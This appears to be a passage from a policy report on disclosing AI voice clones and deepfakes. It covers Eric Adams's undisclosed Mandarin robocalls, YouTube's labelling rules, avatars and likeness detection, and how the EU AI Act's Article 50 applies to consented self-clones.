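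Megan Lazovick of the podcast research firm Edison Research told The Star (*Podcast industry under siege as AI bots flood airways*, 2025) that many people see AI versions of a host's reading as a breach of trust, and as trivialising their connection with the host. If she is right, telling listeners that a reading is AI-generated would avoid deceiving them, but many would still be disappointed.

### The mayor who seemed to speak Mandarin

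Former New York mayor Eric Adams used a clone of his voice without telling the people who heard it. On 16 October 2023 he was presenting a city plan for the responsible use of AI when a reporter asked why a new city chatbot worked only in English. Adams replied that the city had started making robocalls in many languages with his voice. He said people kept stopping him in the street to tell him they hadn't known he spoke Mandarin.

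New York City Mayor Eric Adams does not speak Mandarin, but he used AI to speak it in calls promoting real city hiring events. According to the transcript *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan for Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2023), a reporter asked whether the calls made clear that he doesn't speak the language. Adams said they did not, and mocked the idea of a call that began "Hi, this is Mayor Adams and I don't speak Mandarin". Izaguirre (2023), in *Eric Adams' revelation that he uses AI to speak in Mandarin*, confirmed that the calls contained no notice.

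There were fewer of these calls than the controversy suggests. StateScoop's *NYC Mayor Eric Adams using AI to make robocalls in other languages* reported, citing City Hall, that robocalls had reached almost 4 million New Yorkers since March 2022. Just over 5,000 of the calls were in Spanish, 250 in Yiddish, 160 in Mandarin, 89 in Cantonese and 23 in Haitian Creole. The 160 Mandarin calls seem too few to have led people to stop him "all the time". Adams also said that Bengali and Urdu speakers at hiring halls had heard the calls in their own language, but City Hall's list includes neither language.

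Albert Fox Cahn, who ran the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York watchdog group, told the Associated Press, "The mayor is making deep fakes of himself." He called the practice unethical, especially at taxpayers' expense, and "a creepy vanity project". He agreed that the city needed announcements in New Yorkers' own languages, but objected that the calls persuaded people that Adams spoke languages he didn't.

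Cahn's group answered with a parody in which Adams greets New Yorkers in Klingon and an Elvish language. It took about ten minutes and $50 to make from audio of the mayor's podcast, according to a *New York Times* report that Language Log's *More AI shenanigans* quotes at length. The city's own robocalls had cost about $32,000.

Adams defended the robocalls mainly on grounds of access, arguing that many New Yorkers had never learned about a hiring hall down the block because they couldn't understand the calls. He also compared the robocalls to automated customer service, where callers care only whether they got an answer. He left the ethics to "the philosophical people", because "I've got to run the city".

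The access argument supports translating the calls, but it doesn't explain the missing notice. A human interpreter or a stock voice could have delivered the same information. The comparison with customer service is weak too, because a caller who learns the parking rules from a machine doesn't form a false belief about anyone, whereas the people who stopped Adams in the street did, by his own account. That belief was also useful to a politician. More than 1.5 million New Yorkers speak Spanish at home, and his predecessor, Bill de Blasio, had studied the language and often used it in public, though Adams had said that de Blasio "butchers" it.

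Several readers of Language Log, a linguistics blog, sided with the mayor. One asked how the calls differed from Adams reading out a phonetic transcription, which nobody would mind. Another wanted to keep the word "deepfake" for Cahn's parody, since Adams had consented to the robocalls but not to the Klingon. These are reasonable points, and consent makes the calls far less serious than the Instagram video of Bartlett. But a politician who reads phonetically has at least spoken the words, and he usually has an accent that gives him away, which a clone can remove. A third reader saw no deception because the city had fully disclosed its use of AI, but Adams told reporters after the calls had gone out, not the people who answered the phone.

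The robocalls used a technique close to the one behind Bartlett's Spanish interviews, and neither man needed to know the language. Bartlett's listeners had the original conversation and an app that presented the dub as a translation. The people Adams called had only a voice on the phone, so the notice had to be in the call itself. The city could have put it at the end, in case hearing it first made some people hang up before they heard about the jobs. Adams didn't raise that concern, though it would have been his best argument.

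## YouTube's rules: no label for a cloned voice-over, a permanent one for an avatar

YouTube would let Steven Bartlett post *100 CEOs* without an AI label, because its rules exempt both obvious animation and narration by a clone of the creator's own voice. If he used YouTube's avatar tool to make an eight-second clip of himself, YouTube would automatically add a label he couldn't remove, even though he would have consented to both videos and could have written the words in both.

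### What creators have to declare

YouTube's current rule, in *Disclosing use of GenAI content*, requires creators to declare AI content that makes a real person appear to say or do something they didn't, alters footage of a real event or place, or shows a realistic scene that never happened. They must also declare AI music if it is the main focus of the video. They do this at upload by answering yes to a question headed "AI use", which adds a label that viewers can see.

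YouTube says declaring AI use doesn't reduce a video's audience or earnings. Creators who consistently fail to declare it risk a label they can't change, the removal of videos, or suspension from the Partner Programme, YouTube's revenue-sharing scheme.

YouTube exempts content that nobody would take for real, such as someone riding a unicorn, and minor edits, which it defines as "primarily aesthetic" changes that couldn't mislead a viewer about what happened. Its examples of minor edits include colour adjustment, captions, audio repair, scripts written with generative AI and "Cloning one's own voice to create voiceovers or dubs".

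The last example seems to conflict with the main rule, because a clone reading a script makes a real person appear to say something they didn't say. Presumably the specific exemption takes precedence, but it covers only the voice, so a creator who uses another company's software to generate realistic video of their own talking face has to declare the video.

### How the rule and the label changed

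YouTube added the exemption after it launched the rule. At the launch in March 2024, its *How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content* gave "synthetically generating a person's voice to narrate a video" as something to declare, with no exception for the creator's own voice. By May 2024, YouTube had narrowed the example to cloning someone else's voice, but its list of minor edits didn't yet mention cloning one's own. By April 2026, YouTube's *Disclosing use of altered or synthetic content* included the exemption, without an explanation.

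YouTube's current list of things to declare no longer mentions cloning someone else's voice. The main rule still covers it, but a creator who reads only the examples will find voice cloning mentioned once, among the things that need no label.

YouTube has also changed the label's wording, which now refers to AI instead of "altered or synthetic content". Until 2026, most labels appeared in the expanded description, which viewers see only if they open it. Videos on sensitive topics such as health, elections and finance had a more prominent label on the video itself.

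YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (May 2026) announced that labels on photorealistic or meaningfully altered content now appear directly below the player on ordinary videos and on top of the picture on Shorts, YouTube's short vertical format. Labels on animated or slightly altered videos stay in the description. A label's visibility now depends on how real the video looks, and the help page no longer has its passage about sensitive topics.

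This works better for pictures than for sound. The word "photorealistic" describes an image, so it isn't clear where YouTube would put the label on a video that combines ordinary stock footage with a stranger's cloned voice.

The May 2026 update also introduced automatic detection. YouTube had always reserved the right to label undeclared content, and for a time it said it might tick the disclosure box for creators who mentioned AI in a title or description. Now, if a creator leaves the disclosure question unanswered and YouTube's systems detect significant photorealistic AI use, YouTube adds the label itself. It notifies the creator, who can usually remove the label by answering no.

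Creators can't remove the label from a video made with YouTube's own AI tools, one that YouTube labelled after a manual review, or one containing C2PA metadata, a signed record of how a file was made. In YouTube's May announcement, metadata made the label permanent only if it showed that the content was fully AI-generated, but the current help page applies the rule to any content with C2PA metadata. Read literally, the help page means that a video with a cloned voice-over could get a permanent label because the creator's editing software signed the file, even though the creator didn't have to disclose the voice-over.

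### The case for the exemption, and where it breaks

YouTube hasn't published its reasons for the exemption, but its definition of a minor edit suggests an argument. A voice-over is commentary, so if a creator types the narration for a video about a bridge and has a clone of their voice read it, viewers learn nothing false about the bridge. The creator wrote the words, agreed to the cloning, and is responsible for whatever is on their channel. Labeling every sentence fixed with a cloned voice would also teach viewers to ignore labels, including those on videos that could mislead them.

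I find this fairly convincing for someone like Casey Newton, whose clone reads columns he wrote, but less so when the creator didn't supply or check the words.

YouTube exempts both AI-written scripts and cloned narration from disclosure. Each exemption is reasonable alone, but together they cover a video whose words the creator neither wrote nor read. A chatbot could write the script, the creator's clone could read it and an assistant could upload the video without a declaration, provided the pictures were genuine or clearly unrealistic. YouTube could limit the exemption for cloned narration to words the creator wrote or approved, though it would have to trust creators to report this truthfully.

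Creators must declare AI content that makes it appear that someone gave advice they "did not actually give", which could include a health or finance video. Suppose a doctor's staff write a video about blood pressure drugs and her cloned voice narrates it. If she checked and approved the script, the advice is fairly hers and the exemption for cloning your own voice applies. If she never saw it, the rule on advice should apply, even though the voice is her own. The two videos could be identical, so neither viewers nor YouTube could tell which rule applied.

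The old, more prominent label for sensitive topics wouldn't have solved this, because it mostly depended on the creator declaring something first. In July 2026, according to Stout (2026) in *Made on YouTube 2026*, YouTube clarified that AI personas posing as human experts on health, legal, financial or political subjects can't earn money, naming AI "doctors" and "lawyers" as examples. That policy is aimed at invented experts, whereas a real doctor's clone has a licensed and accountable person behind it. This is much less reassuring if she doesn't know what the clone is recommending.

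The labeling exemption explicitly mentions dubs, even though software usually chooses the words in a machine-translated dub. Creators who use outside dubbing software have at least decided to dub their videos, but YouTube's automatic dubbing doesn't require that decision. Android Central's *YouTube's new trick automatically re-dubs any video into your native tongue* reported in September 2025 that the feature used machine translation and synthetic voices and was on by default for eligible channels. Creators could review dubs before publication or opt out, but one who did nothing might appear to speak a language they didn't know, in sentences nobody had checked.

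According to YouTube's *Unlocking a global audience with auto dubbing*, more than 6 million people a day watched at least ten minutes of automatically dubbed video in December 2025. Auto dubbing now covers 27 languages. In eight of them, a feature called Expressive Speech is meant to preserve the creator's original delivery, which makes the dub sound more like something the creator really said.

Platforms do label the dubs they make themselves. When YouTube widened access to its dubbing tool in December 2024, it said it would label the videos as auto-dubbed and let viewers switch back to the original audio. In August 2025, Meta promised to tell viewers when its AI has translated a reel. I think these notices are more useful than a general AI label, because they tell viewers that the words are a translation. A creator who makes an equally convincing dub with another company's software doesn't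 have to tell viewers anything.

### The avatar tool

YouTube began offering avatars, digital doubles of a creator's face and voice, for Shorts in April 2026 and presented them again at Google's developer conference in May. The creator types a description of a scene, and the software generates a clip of up to eight seconds with matching lip movements, expressions and gestures. Creators can make several clips back to back, according to PetaPixel's *YouTube Shorts Now Lets Creators Clone Themselves in Videos*. They can also insert themselves into some Shorts made by other people.

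To make an avatar, a person must be at least 18 and own a channel. They then record a "live selfie" in YouTube's app, speaking and following prompts to perform an action. The recording must contain no other faces or voices. Because the capture is live, it should be hard for someone else to build an avatar from a creator's old videos. YouTube doesn't list an identity document among the requirements, so the check has much the same limits as ElevenLabs' live check.

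Only the channel owner can use the avatar to make original videos, but other users may be able to remix a Short in which it appears. PPC Land (2026) described a remixing tool, launched alongside avatars in May, that uses Google's Gemini Omni model to transform up to ten seconds of someone else's Short from a text prompt and generate new audio for it. Remixes link back to the source. Creators who want full control over their avatar also have to turn off visual remixing, which deletes any existing remixes.

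When a creator deletes an avatar, YouTube permanently removes the recorded face and voice data. It also deletes avatars automatically after three years without new content. Published videos that use the avatar, and remixes of them, stay up until the creator removes them separately.

The tool's regional availability is less clear. PPC Land reported that YouTube left the EU and the UK out of Gemini Omni remixing at launch. YouTube's instructions for avatars mention a gradual rollout but no such exclusion.

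Every avatar clip carries YouTube's AI disclosure. Clips that creators publish or download also carry a visible watermark, C2PA data and SynthID, a hidden watermark from Google DeepMind. The disclosure is permanent because YouTube doesn't let creators change the label on anything made with its own tools. YouTube doesn't control labels on other sites, so if someone posts a downloaded clip elsewhere, viewers depend on the marks in the file and on whether that site reads them.

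| Video | Must the creator declare it? | Can the creator remove the label? |
|---|---|---|
| Real or plainly unrealistic pictures, narrated by the creator's own clone | No | Usually, if YouTube adds one, but not if the file has C2PA data |
| Realistic talking head of the creator, made with another company's software | Yes | Not if the file has C2PA data or YouTube applied the label after a manual review |
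| Clip made with the creator's YouTube avatar | No, YouTube does it | No |
| Stranger's realistic clone of the creator | Yes | As for another company's talking head, and the label gives no permission |

YouTube has good reasons to be stricter about avatars. It makes the clip itself, so it knows the clip is synthetic and can label it without any work from the creator. The clip also shows a scene that never took place. With a voice-over made elsewhere, YouTube would have to rely on the creator's honesty or on detectors that make mistakes.

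YouTube's label for avatar clips doesn't tell viewers that the person agreed to be copied, although these clips are among the few synthetic videos for which YouTube has good evidence of that agreement. YouTube now uses a single label format for all photorealistic AI content, so a creator's authorised avatar and a stranger's deepfake of the same person can carry the same notice. YouTube could tell viewers about the authorisation by adding a line such as "made by this channel's owner with their own avatar".

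### TikTok and Meta

TikTok and Meta started with broader rules than YouTube's. Meta announced in February 2024 that users would have to label photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio that they had created or altered digitally. TikTok's rule covered realistic AI-generated images, audio and video. As first announced, neither rule made an exception for a creator's own voice, so, read literally, both required a label on cloned narration that needs none on YouTube. Either company may have changed its rule since. A creator who posts the same video on all three platforms would do best to disclose the clone on each, and one with viewers in the EU may have to label it by law.

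### Finding copies that nobody authorised

Since impersonators don't label their fakes, YouTube also built a tool that searches for them, likeness detection, with the Creative Artists Agency, a Hollywood talent agency. It opened the tool to members of its Partner Programme in October 2025 and to all adult creators in May 2026, though it isn't available in every country. YouTube's help page and Rijo (2026), in *Likeness detection*, describe how it works:

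1. **Enrolment.** A channel's owner or manager agrees to a biometric search, submits a government-issued photo ID and records a short selfie video. Verification can take up to five days.
2. **Template.** YouTube turns the selfie video, along with images of the person's face from their own uploads, into a mathematical description of the face.
3. **Matching.** YouTube scans each new upload once and compares the faces in it with the enrolled templates. It discards the data on everyone else's faces, and it doesn't scan older videos.
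4. **Review.** Possible matches appear in a queue, which the creator can filter by views or by the size of the uploader's channel.
5. **Action.** The creator can ask YouTube to remove the video as a privacy violation, file a copyright request if it reuses their footage, or archive the match and leave the video up.

The queue can also contain genuine footage, such as clips from the creator's own videos that other channels have reposted. YouTube won't remove these on privacy grounds, so the creator has to use copyright law instead. YouTube may also refuse to remove synthetic videos that are parody or satire.

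A label doesn't protect the uploader much. In 2024 YouTube began accepting privacy complaints about AI copies, and one factor it considered was whether the uploader had clearly disclosed the AI use, according to 80 Level, a news site for game developers. Disclosure could therefore help an uploader's case, but YouTube's *Impersonation policy* states that it is "not a free pass". The policy bans using someone's AI-generated voice or likeness to suggest falsely that they own or authorise a channel's content.

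Since August 2026 a match can also lead to a likeness claim, which can block the video completely. The uploader doesn't get a strike, the penalty mark that YouTube puts on channels that break its rules. They can dispute the claim on four grounds, listed by Rijo (2026), in *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*:

- The person gave explicit consent, meaning documented and verified permission to use their voice or likeness.
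- The video is parody or satire, or serves the public interest.
- The recording is authentic, and nobody altered it or made it with AI.
- The person named in the claim doesn't appear in the video.

The August announcement didn't specify a timetable for reviewing disputes, the share that succeed, or whether a human reviews every one.

### What happens to a creator's own authorised copies

The tool matches faces whether or not the person agreed to the copy. If Bartlett licensed his digital double to a company for a training video, and the company uploaded the video to its own channel, it could appear in his queue alongside the scams. YouTube's instructions don't describe a way to register the video as authorised in advance. He would archive the match, and the video would stay up.

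Viewers never see that decision. A creator might archive a video because they authorised it, found it funny or couldn't be bothered to complain, so YouTube can't treat the archive as a list of approved copies.

Editors and managers can also review matches on the creator's behalf, and might file a claim by mistake because they don't know about the licence. The company would then have to dispute the claim by showing documented consent. YouTube asks for evidence of authorisation only at this point, when it may already have blocked the video. A company that licenses a creator's clone would be wise to get the permission in writing and to tell whoever manages the creator's channel.

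Authorised or harmless copies may be quite common in the queues. Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026) reported YouTube's statement that creators had flagged relatively few videos for removal over the previous year. Amjad Hanif, a YouTube vice president, said that most matches were "fairly benign or additive to their overall business". YouTube didn't publish numbers, Hanif has an interest in making the problem sound small, and creators may have left videos up because complaining takes time. Still, the claim is believable because most people using the tool then were established creators, who benefit when fans circulate clips of them.

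### Voices without faces

Likeness detection was built around faces, which leaves podcasters and narrators with less protection. In April 2026 it matched only faces. Creators had to find clones of their voice themselves, and YouTube told them to file a privacy complaint when they did. At its September event, YouTube announced that it would add speaking voices later in the year. *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* (Macdonald, 2026) described voice as an extra layer to make matches more accurate. That would help YouTube judge a doubtful face, but it may not find a cloned voice reading over stock footage in a video with no face.

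Singers were the first to get a more direct tool. *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* (Diab, 2026) announced on 4 December 2026 that YouTube was starting to roll out a system that scans for AI-generated content simulating a participating artist's singing voice. The artist can request removal or leave the content up. As with faces, an artist approves a copy by leaving it up, and listeners aren't told.

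## The European Union's rule: a consented clone can still be a deep fake

YouTube doesn't require a label on narration by a clone of the creator's own voice, but EU law may require one on the same video. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has required anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deep fake to disclose it. Whether something is a deep fake depends on how it would come across to an audience, so a creator's clone of themselves can qualify even though they consented to it and nobody meant to deceive anyone.

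### Toolmakers mark the file, creators tell the audience

Article 50 gives toolmakers and creators separate duties. A company that develops an AI system and offers it under its own name is a "provider", and its system must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that other software can detect them. A person or organisation that uses an AI system professionally is a "deployer", and a deployer who makes a deep fake must tell people that AI generated or altered it.

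Creators have to disclose deep fakes themselves, even if their cloning software watermarks every file. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), people must be able to see or hear the notice without special tools or extra steps, so a podcaster, for example, has to tell listeners that the voice is cloned.

The Commission published these guidelines on 20 July 2026, less than two weeks before Article 50 took effect. They aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The voluntary Code of Practice from June 2026 sets out practical steps for providers and deployers. The Commission has judged it adequate, so authorities will mainly check whether signatories follow it. The law firm Reed Smith put the number of signatories at about 190 by the end of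 July.

Under the European Commission's Code, providers of audio or video tools must normally use both signed metadata and a hidden watermark, and offer a free way to detect these marks. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking.

The marking duty applies to AI systems, including open-source ones, but not to models released on their own. It therefore probably does not cover the voice models that Mistral and the Qwen team offer for download, although a company that builds a cloning service on one of them would have to mark the output.

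The Commission also exempts some assistive voices from marking. Some disabled people speak through software that turns their input into speech, sometimes in a voice made for them, and the Commission reasons that this doesn't change the meaning of what they express. But elsewhere in the same list, it names "synthesis of realistic speech in a specific person's voice" as something that toolmakers must mark. The exemption probably covers an author who has lost her voice and types sentences for her clone to speak. It doesn't cover an author who does the same for convenience, though the two files could be indistinguishable.

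The exemption covers only the machine-readable mark. The guidelines don't include a similar exemption from the duty to label deep fakes, so a disabled podcaster who publishes in a cloned voice may still have to notify listeners.

### Who counts as a professional user

The Act does not apply to people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The Commission counts business, freelance work and any activity that regularly brings in money as professional. That covers a podcaster with sponsors and probably a YouTuber who earns advertising revenue. Someone who clones her own voice for a hobby podcast that earns nothing is probably exempt.

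The Commission's guidelines list making deep fakes in a private capacity and sharing them on social media as an example of exempt use. A fan who clones a podcaster's voice without permission and posts it for fun therefore has no labelling duty under the Act, while a working podcaster has to label even an honest clone of her own voice. The fan may still be breaking other laws, such as data protection law.

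Creators outside the EU have the same duty if they expect people in the EU to see or hear the result. Posting a deep fake on the open internet is enough to meet this condition, so Article 50 applies to Casey Newton's podcast from the US and Steven Bartlett's from the UK.

When staff use AI on a company's behalf, the company is the deployer. FlightStory Studio, rather than Bartlett, would probably have to provide the notice on any new episodes of *100 CEOs*. A client who commissions work without deciding whether or how the contractor uses AI isn't a deployer, and neither is a site that only hosts the content, though the Commission strongly encourages hosts to preserve labels and marks.

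### The four criteria for a deep fake

Under the AI Act, a deep fake is an image, audio recording or video that AI has made or altered, that resembles someone or something that exists, and that "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". The guidelines divide this definition into four criteria, all of which a deep fake must meet. The European Commission's question-and-answer page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* lists three criteria with much the same content.

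To count as a deep fake, content must first resemble its subject to an appreciable degree, though it doesn't have to be identical. The deployer has to judge how far it reproduces the subject's distinctive features. A working voice clone will nearly always meet this condition.

The subject must also be "existing", which the Commission reads to include anyone or anything that could plausibly exist or have existed. Dragons don't count, and neither do elephants driving cars. A self-clone meets this test because its owner exists, but the test may matter for stock voices. The guidelines count realistic AI-generated personas as persons, so a publisher might not avoid the rule by replacing a clone of the author with a realistic voice that belongs to nobody.

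The subject of a deep fake must be a person, object, place, entity or event. For persons, the European Commission includes digital replicas of real people and personal characteristics such as voice, behaviour and performances.

Finally, the content must falsely appear authentic or truthful. Content is authentic if it is what it purports to be in its source or how it was made, and truthful if what it represents is correct. Either kind of false appearance is enough, so a clone that reads only true sentences can still be a deep fake.

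Deployers have to judge this appearance as a whole, including the message, the setting and what the audience expects. Film audiences, for example, don't expect every background to be real. If the foreseeable audience includes children or people who know little about AI, content that would mislead them may count as a deep fake. Deployers needn't consider everyone who might later see a copy, so they can judge a recording meant only for subscribers by how it would appear to those subscribers.

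| Deep fake, according to the Commission | Not a deep fake |
|---|---|
| Cloned voices of a newspaper podcast's regular presenters and a guest, discussing news | Cloned voices for fictional characters in audiobooks, games or animation, if nobody is deceived about who the narrators are |
| Realistic avatar of a company's chief executive congratulating employees on the year's results | Radio broadcast with adjusted volume and less noise, but the same words and way of speaking |
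| Video of someone who resembles a politician giving a speech | Real presenter in front of an AI-altered animation of retreating glaciers |

A podcast with a repaired sentence falls between these examples. Cloned speech changes the words, so the radio example doesn't cover it, but the Commission also allows for insignificant edits that hardly affect how people judge the content. Correcting "Tuesday" to "Thursday" would probably qualify, but adding an endorsement the host never recorded would not. The guidelines set no percentage, unlike the audiobook trade's.

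### Consent and honest intent

The four criteria don't include consent. Reed Smith concludes that consent has "no bearing" on whether content is a deep fake, and that a realistic synthetic voice-over may need a label even if everyone involved authorised it. The European Commission also says the assessment is objective, so content can be a deep fake even if the deployer didn't mean to mislead anyone.

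The Commission's examples don't mention consent, but they fit this reading. The company itself would almost certainly make the avatar that congratulates its employees, with the chief executive's approval. The podcast example doesn't specify who cloned the presenters, but it makes no exception for a newspaper that cloned its own staff with their agreement.

A creator could still argue that her authorised clone is authentic, because the Commission defines authenticity by "source or creation process" and she is the source of the recording. But listeners would assume that she spoke the sentences, and she never did. The Commission counts the involvement of real people and their actual behaviour as part of authenticity, so it would probably reject her argument, though a court might not.

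Consent matters much more under other laws. People who publish deep fakes of others also have to respect rights over images and voices, and data protection law if the person is alive. A stranger's clone of a podcaster could therefore be correctly labelled and still be illegal.

The label is the same for authorised and unauthorised clones, so the audience can't tell from it whether a clone was authorised. The machine-readable mark isn't designed to show this either. According to the guidelines, marking is about how AI made the content, not who created it, and providers shouldn't process information about the creator for marking or detection.

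The Code of Practice encourages providers to record the AI system, the company behind it and the time of creation. At a user's request, the provider can also include personal information in the metadata, preferably in a separate field, as long as this complies with data protection law. A creator could perhaps use that field to state that she authorised the clone, but the Code doesn't require anyone to record authorisation.

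### The lighter duty for artistic works

The Act has a lighter rule for deep fakes in "evidently" artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or similar works. Deployers still have to disclose them, but in a way that doesn't spoil the work. Under the European Commission's Code, they can do this with a label next to the audio in an app, a line in the description or credits, or a notice on the packaging.

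The Commission interprets the categories strictly. The audience must be able to recognise what kind of work something is, and purely informative or commercial content doesn't qualify. If a work is both creative and informative, the full duty applies. The lighter duty covers a film with a digital replica of a dead actor, but not a news podcast. Newton's columns and Bartlett's business stories are meant to inform people, so they probably need the full notice, even though *100 CEOs* is animated.

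Joanna Penn's novella is evidently fiction, so a notice beside the audio should be enough. The audio may not even be a deep fake, since the Commission exempts cloned voices for fictional characters when nobody is deceived about the narrator. But a shop that credited Penn as the narrator without mentioning the clone would be deceiving listeners about the narrator.

### What the Code asks for in sound and on screen

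Deployers who sign the Code must open an audio deep fake with a short spoken disclaimer in plain words, in the language of the recording or in English. Where appropriate, they also state whether AI generated or altered the audio, and the Code encourages them to specify what the AI altered.

Listeners may join late or hear only a clip, so signatories must also repeat the notice at regular intervals where appropriate, and at least after interruptions such as adverts. The reminder can be a phrase, a tone or an "earcon", a short sound with a known meaning. According to BCLP's *The AI Office has published its first Code of Practice*, an early draft required repetition in any audio deep fake of 30 seconds or more, unless it was part of an evidently artistic work. The final Code sets no minimum length.

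If the listener has a screen, for example on a phone or in a car, signatories must also show a visual label, so a podcaster will usually need both a spoken and a visual notice. Signatories may replace the opening words with an earcon (a short, recognisable sound) if they explain it to the public. The Commission plans an EU-wide audio signal, but the Code doesn't yet include one.

For video and images, the Code provides a free EU icon built around the letters "AI". One version adds "generated", another adds "modified", and a third leaves room for further information. In user tests in several member states, designs with a word beside the letters were significantly clearer and easier to notice. None of the versions shows that a real person approved the copy.

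Deployers may use their own equivalent label instead. On a video, the label must appear at the start, at regular intervals where possible, and after advert breaks. A spoken notice can accompany it but can't replace it.

### A memoir, an essay and a dubbed video

The Commission hasn't ruled on the three cases below, so the answers are inferences from the guidelines and the Code. They assume the creator made the recording on or after 2 August 2026, because the Act doesn't require labels on older deep fakes. Both editions of *Melania* and the 2025 episodes of *100 CEOs* are therefore exempt, though the Commission encourages people to label old material.

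| Step | Memoir read by the author's clone | Essay read by the writer's clone | Video dubbed in the speaker's cloned voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional use? | Yes, if it is on sale | Yes, if the newsletter or podcast earns money | Yes, if the channel earns money |
| Who owes the notice? | The author or publisher, depending on who controls the use of AI | The writer or their company | The creator, if they ordered the dub |
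| Resembles an existing person? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Falsely appears authentic? | Yes, as if the author had read it | Yes, as if the writer had read it | Probably, as if the speaker knew the language |
| Lighter artistic duty? | Arguable | Probably not | Depends on the video |
| Safest notice | Spoken at the start, with reminders and a label on screen | The same | "AI modified" icon at the start and at intervals |

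The memoir is the hardest to classify as creative or informative. It involves creative choices, which suggests the lighter duty, but it also tells people what happened, and the informative side prevails. A cautious author would open with a sentence such as "An AI copy of the author's voice reads this book" and repeat it, perhaps between chapters. If the lighter duty applies, a narrator credit like Audible's "voice replica" might be enough, provided listeners see it before they start.

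The essay is close to the Commission's podcast example. The guidelines leave some room to argue that paying subscribers already know about the clone, so the narration doesn't falsely appear to be a real reading. But new subscribers join all the time, and adding a one-sentence spoken disclosure is easier than dealing with a legal dispute.

AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest needs a label, unless a competent person has reviewed its substance and someone takes editorial responsibility. Deep fakes have no such exception. It seems strange that a writer who has a clone read an essay she wrote entirely herself must tell the audience about the clone, when a website can publish a properly reviewed chatbot article without a label.

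If the clone read a chatbot's essay instead, the notice on the audio could be the same. The law here covers the sound, so listeners would still not know who or what wrote the essay.

The Commission's guidelines treat AI translation of text as a minor change that needs no mark, but they don't cover translated speech. A dub in a clone of the speaker's own voice is probably a deep fake, because it can persuade people that the speaker really knows the language, as Eric Adams's robocalls did in New York. A creator might argue that audiences are used to dubbing and don't expect the original speaker's voice, but that argument only works for a dub by an actor or a stock voice.

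It is less clear who must give the notice when a platform dubs a video automatically. The deployer is whoever takes responsibility for the decision to use the system and for how it is used. If YouTube dubs a video by default and the creator never opens the settings, the deployer seems more likely to be YouTube, although the creator could have reviewed the dub or opted out. YouTube has said it labels these videos as auto-dubbed, which reduces the practical problem but doesn't settle who is legally responsible.

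### A voice-over that YouTube exempts

Suppose a documentary maker narrates real footage of a flood with a clone of her own voice. YouTube treats the clone as a minor edit and doesn't ask her to declare it. The Commission's examples of minor edits include noise reduction, colour correction and volume changes, but not new speech in a real person's voice. If she earns money from the channel and has viewers in the EU, the EU rule probably requires her to label the video.

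She could declare AI use on YouTube anyway. The European Commission lets deployers rely on a platform's labelling tool if its label is clear and noticeable. But YouTube puts some labels in the expanded description, and the Commission doesn't consider information hidden under layers of menus clear. Putting the icon in the picture herself would be safer.

YouTube's exemption doesn't itself break Article 50, since a site that only hosts a video isn't its deployer. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, separately requires very large platforms to reduce systemic risks. It suggests prominent markings on deceptive images, audio and video as one way to do so.

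### Fines

National market surveillance authorities enforce most of these rules, and anyone can complain to them. The maximum fine for a business is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized businesses, the lower figure applies, so a podcast company with a turnover of €200,000 would face at most €6,000.

Authorities must also consider how serious the breach was, whether it was deliberate and whether the offender cooperated. Creators who don't sign the Code can comply in other ways, but they may have to explain in more detail how they do so. *When marketing meets GenAI*, a guide by the law firm Bird & Bird, suggests that advertisers use the Code as a baseline and record why they depart from it.

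Consumer and data protection authorities could also act against a creator. Reed Smith reports that they currently do most of the scrutiny of synthetic content, and that a missing AI notice could count as a misleading omission under consumer law.

### Is the definition too broad?

In a letter of 17 June 2026 about the draft guidelines, ACT (2026), which represents commercial broadcasters, and seven other media associations argued that the Commission had stretched "existing" in the Act to mean "realistic". They also objected that it judged content by its effect on the most easily misled viewer instead of an average one. They said the Act sets the latest point at which disclosure must happen and doesn't require repeated notices, which they argued would be especially disruptive in audio.

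Their main practical worry was that people would stop noticing labels that appeared everywhere, as Sophia Wistehube, a lawyer for the European Broadcasting Union, warned in the EBU's *European media call on the Commission to refrain from unhelpful labelling obligations* (2026). The software industry group BSA and its partners made a similar point and asked the Commission to match the labelling duty to the actual risk of deception. EuroCommerce (2026), which represents retailers, complained that the draft could cover an AI-generated living room used to show off a sofa.

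The Commission kept most of its approach in the final text. European Outdoor Group's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* notes that it added digital replicas and distinctive personal characteristics, and that it judges false appearance more by context. For instance, a real car in front of an AI-generated background isn't a deep fake as long as the advert doesn't mislead people about the car.

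The Commission reasons from the purpose of Article 50, which is to reduce impersonation, deception, manipulation and fraud. An invented but plausible person or event can deceive people as effectively as a copy of a real one. The Commission considers vulnerable groups because they are easier to mislead, and it wants later reminders for people who miss the beginning.

In the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave the broader reason that Europeans "have a right to know" whether AI has made or altered what they see, hear or read.

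The argument about the word "existing" doesn't affect self-clones, because the cloned person exists, but the proposal to label only content with a real risk of deception could make a large difference. Someone who hears Newton's clone read Newton's column correctly believes that the words are Newton's and is mistaken only about whether he recorded them himself. That mistake does the listener little harm, so a label seems excessive if it is meant as a warning, but it is appropriate if people have a right to know how a recording was made.

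There is also a practical argument against exempting consented clones, though it isn't in the guidelines. Listeners can't tell from a recording whether the speaker consented, so they wouldn't know whether an unlabelled clone was authorised or illegal. A publisher could falsely claim consent until someone checked.

For self-clones, the strongest criticism of the label is that it gives too little information. *Contribution to the European Commission's consultation on the draft guidelines* (2026), by the European think tank Interface, points out that harmless content gets the same label as a potentially misleading deep fake. The Code's recitals partly concede this, since under them the notice isn't meant to tell people whether content is trustworthy. The broadcasters fear that audiences will treat the notice as a sign of unreliability anyway, which would be unfair to an author who had approved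 every sentence.

The Commission plans to explore an interactive layer behind the icon that shows where content came from and what AI changed. The layer could also show whether the person in the recording agreed to the copy, but the Code doesn't list consent among its contents.

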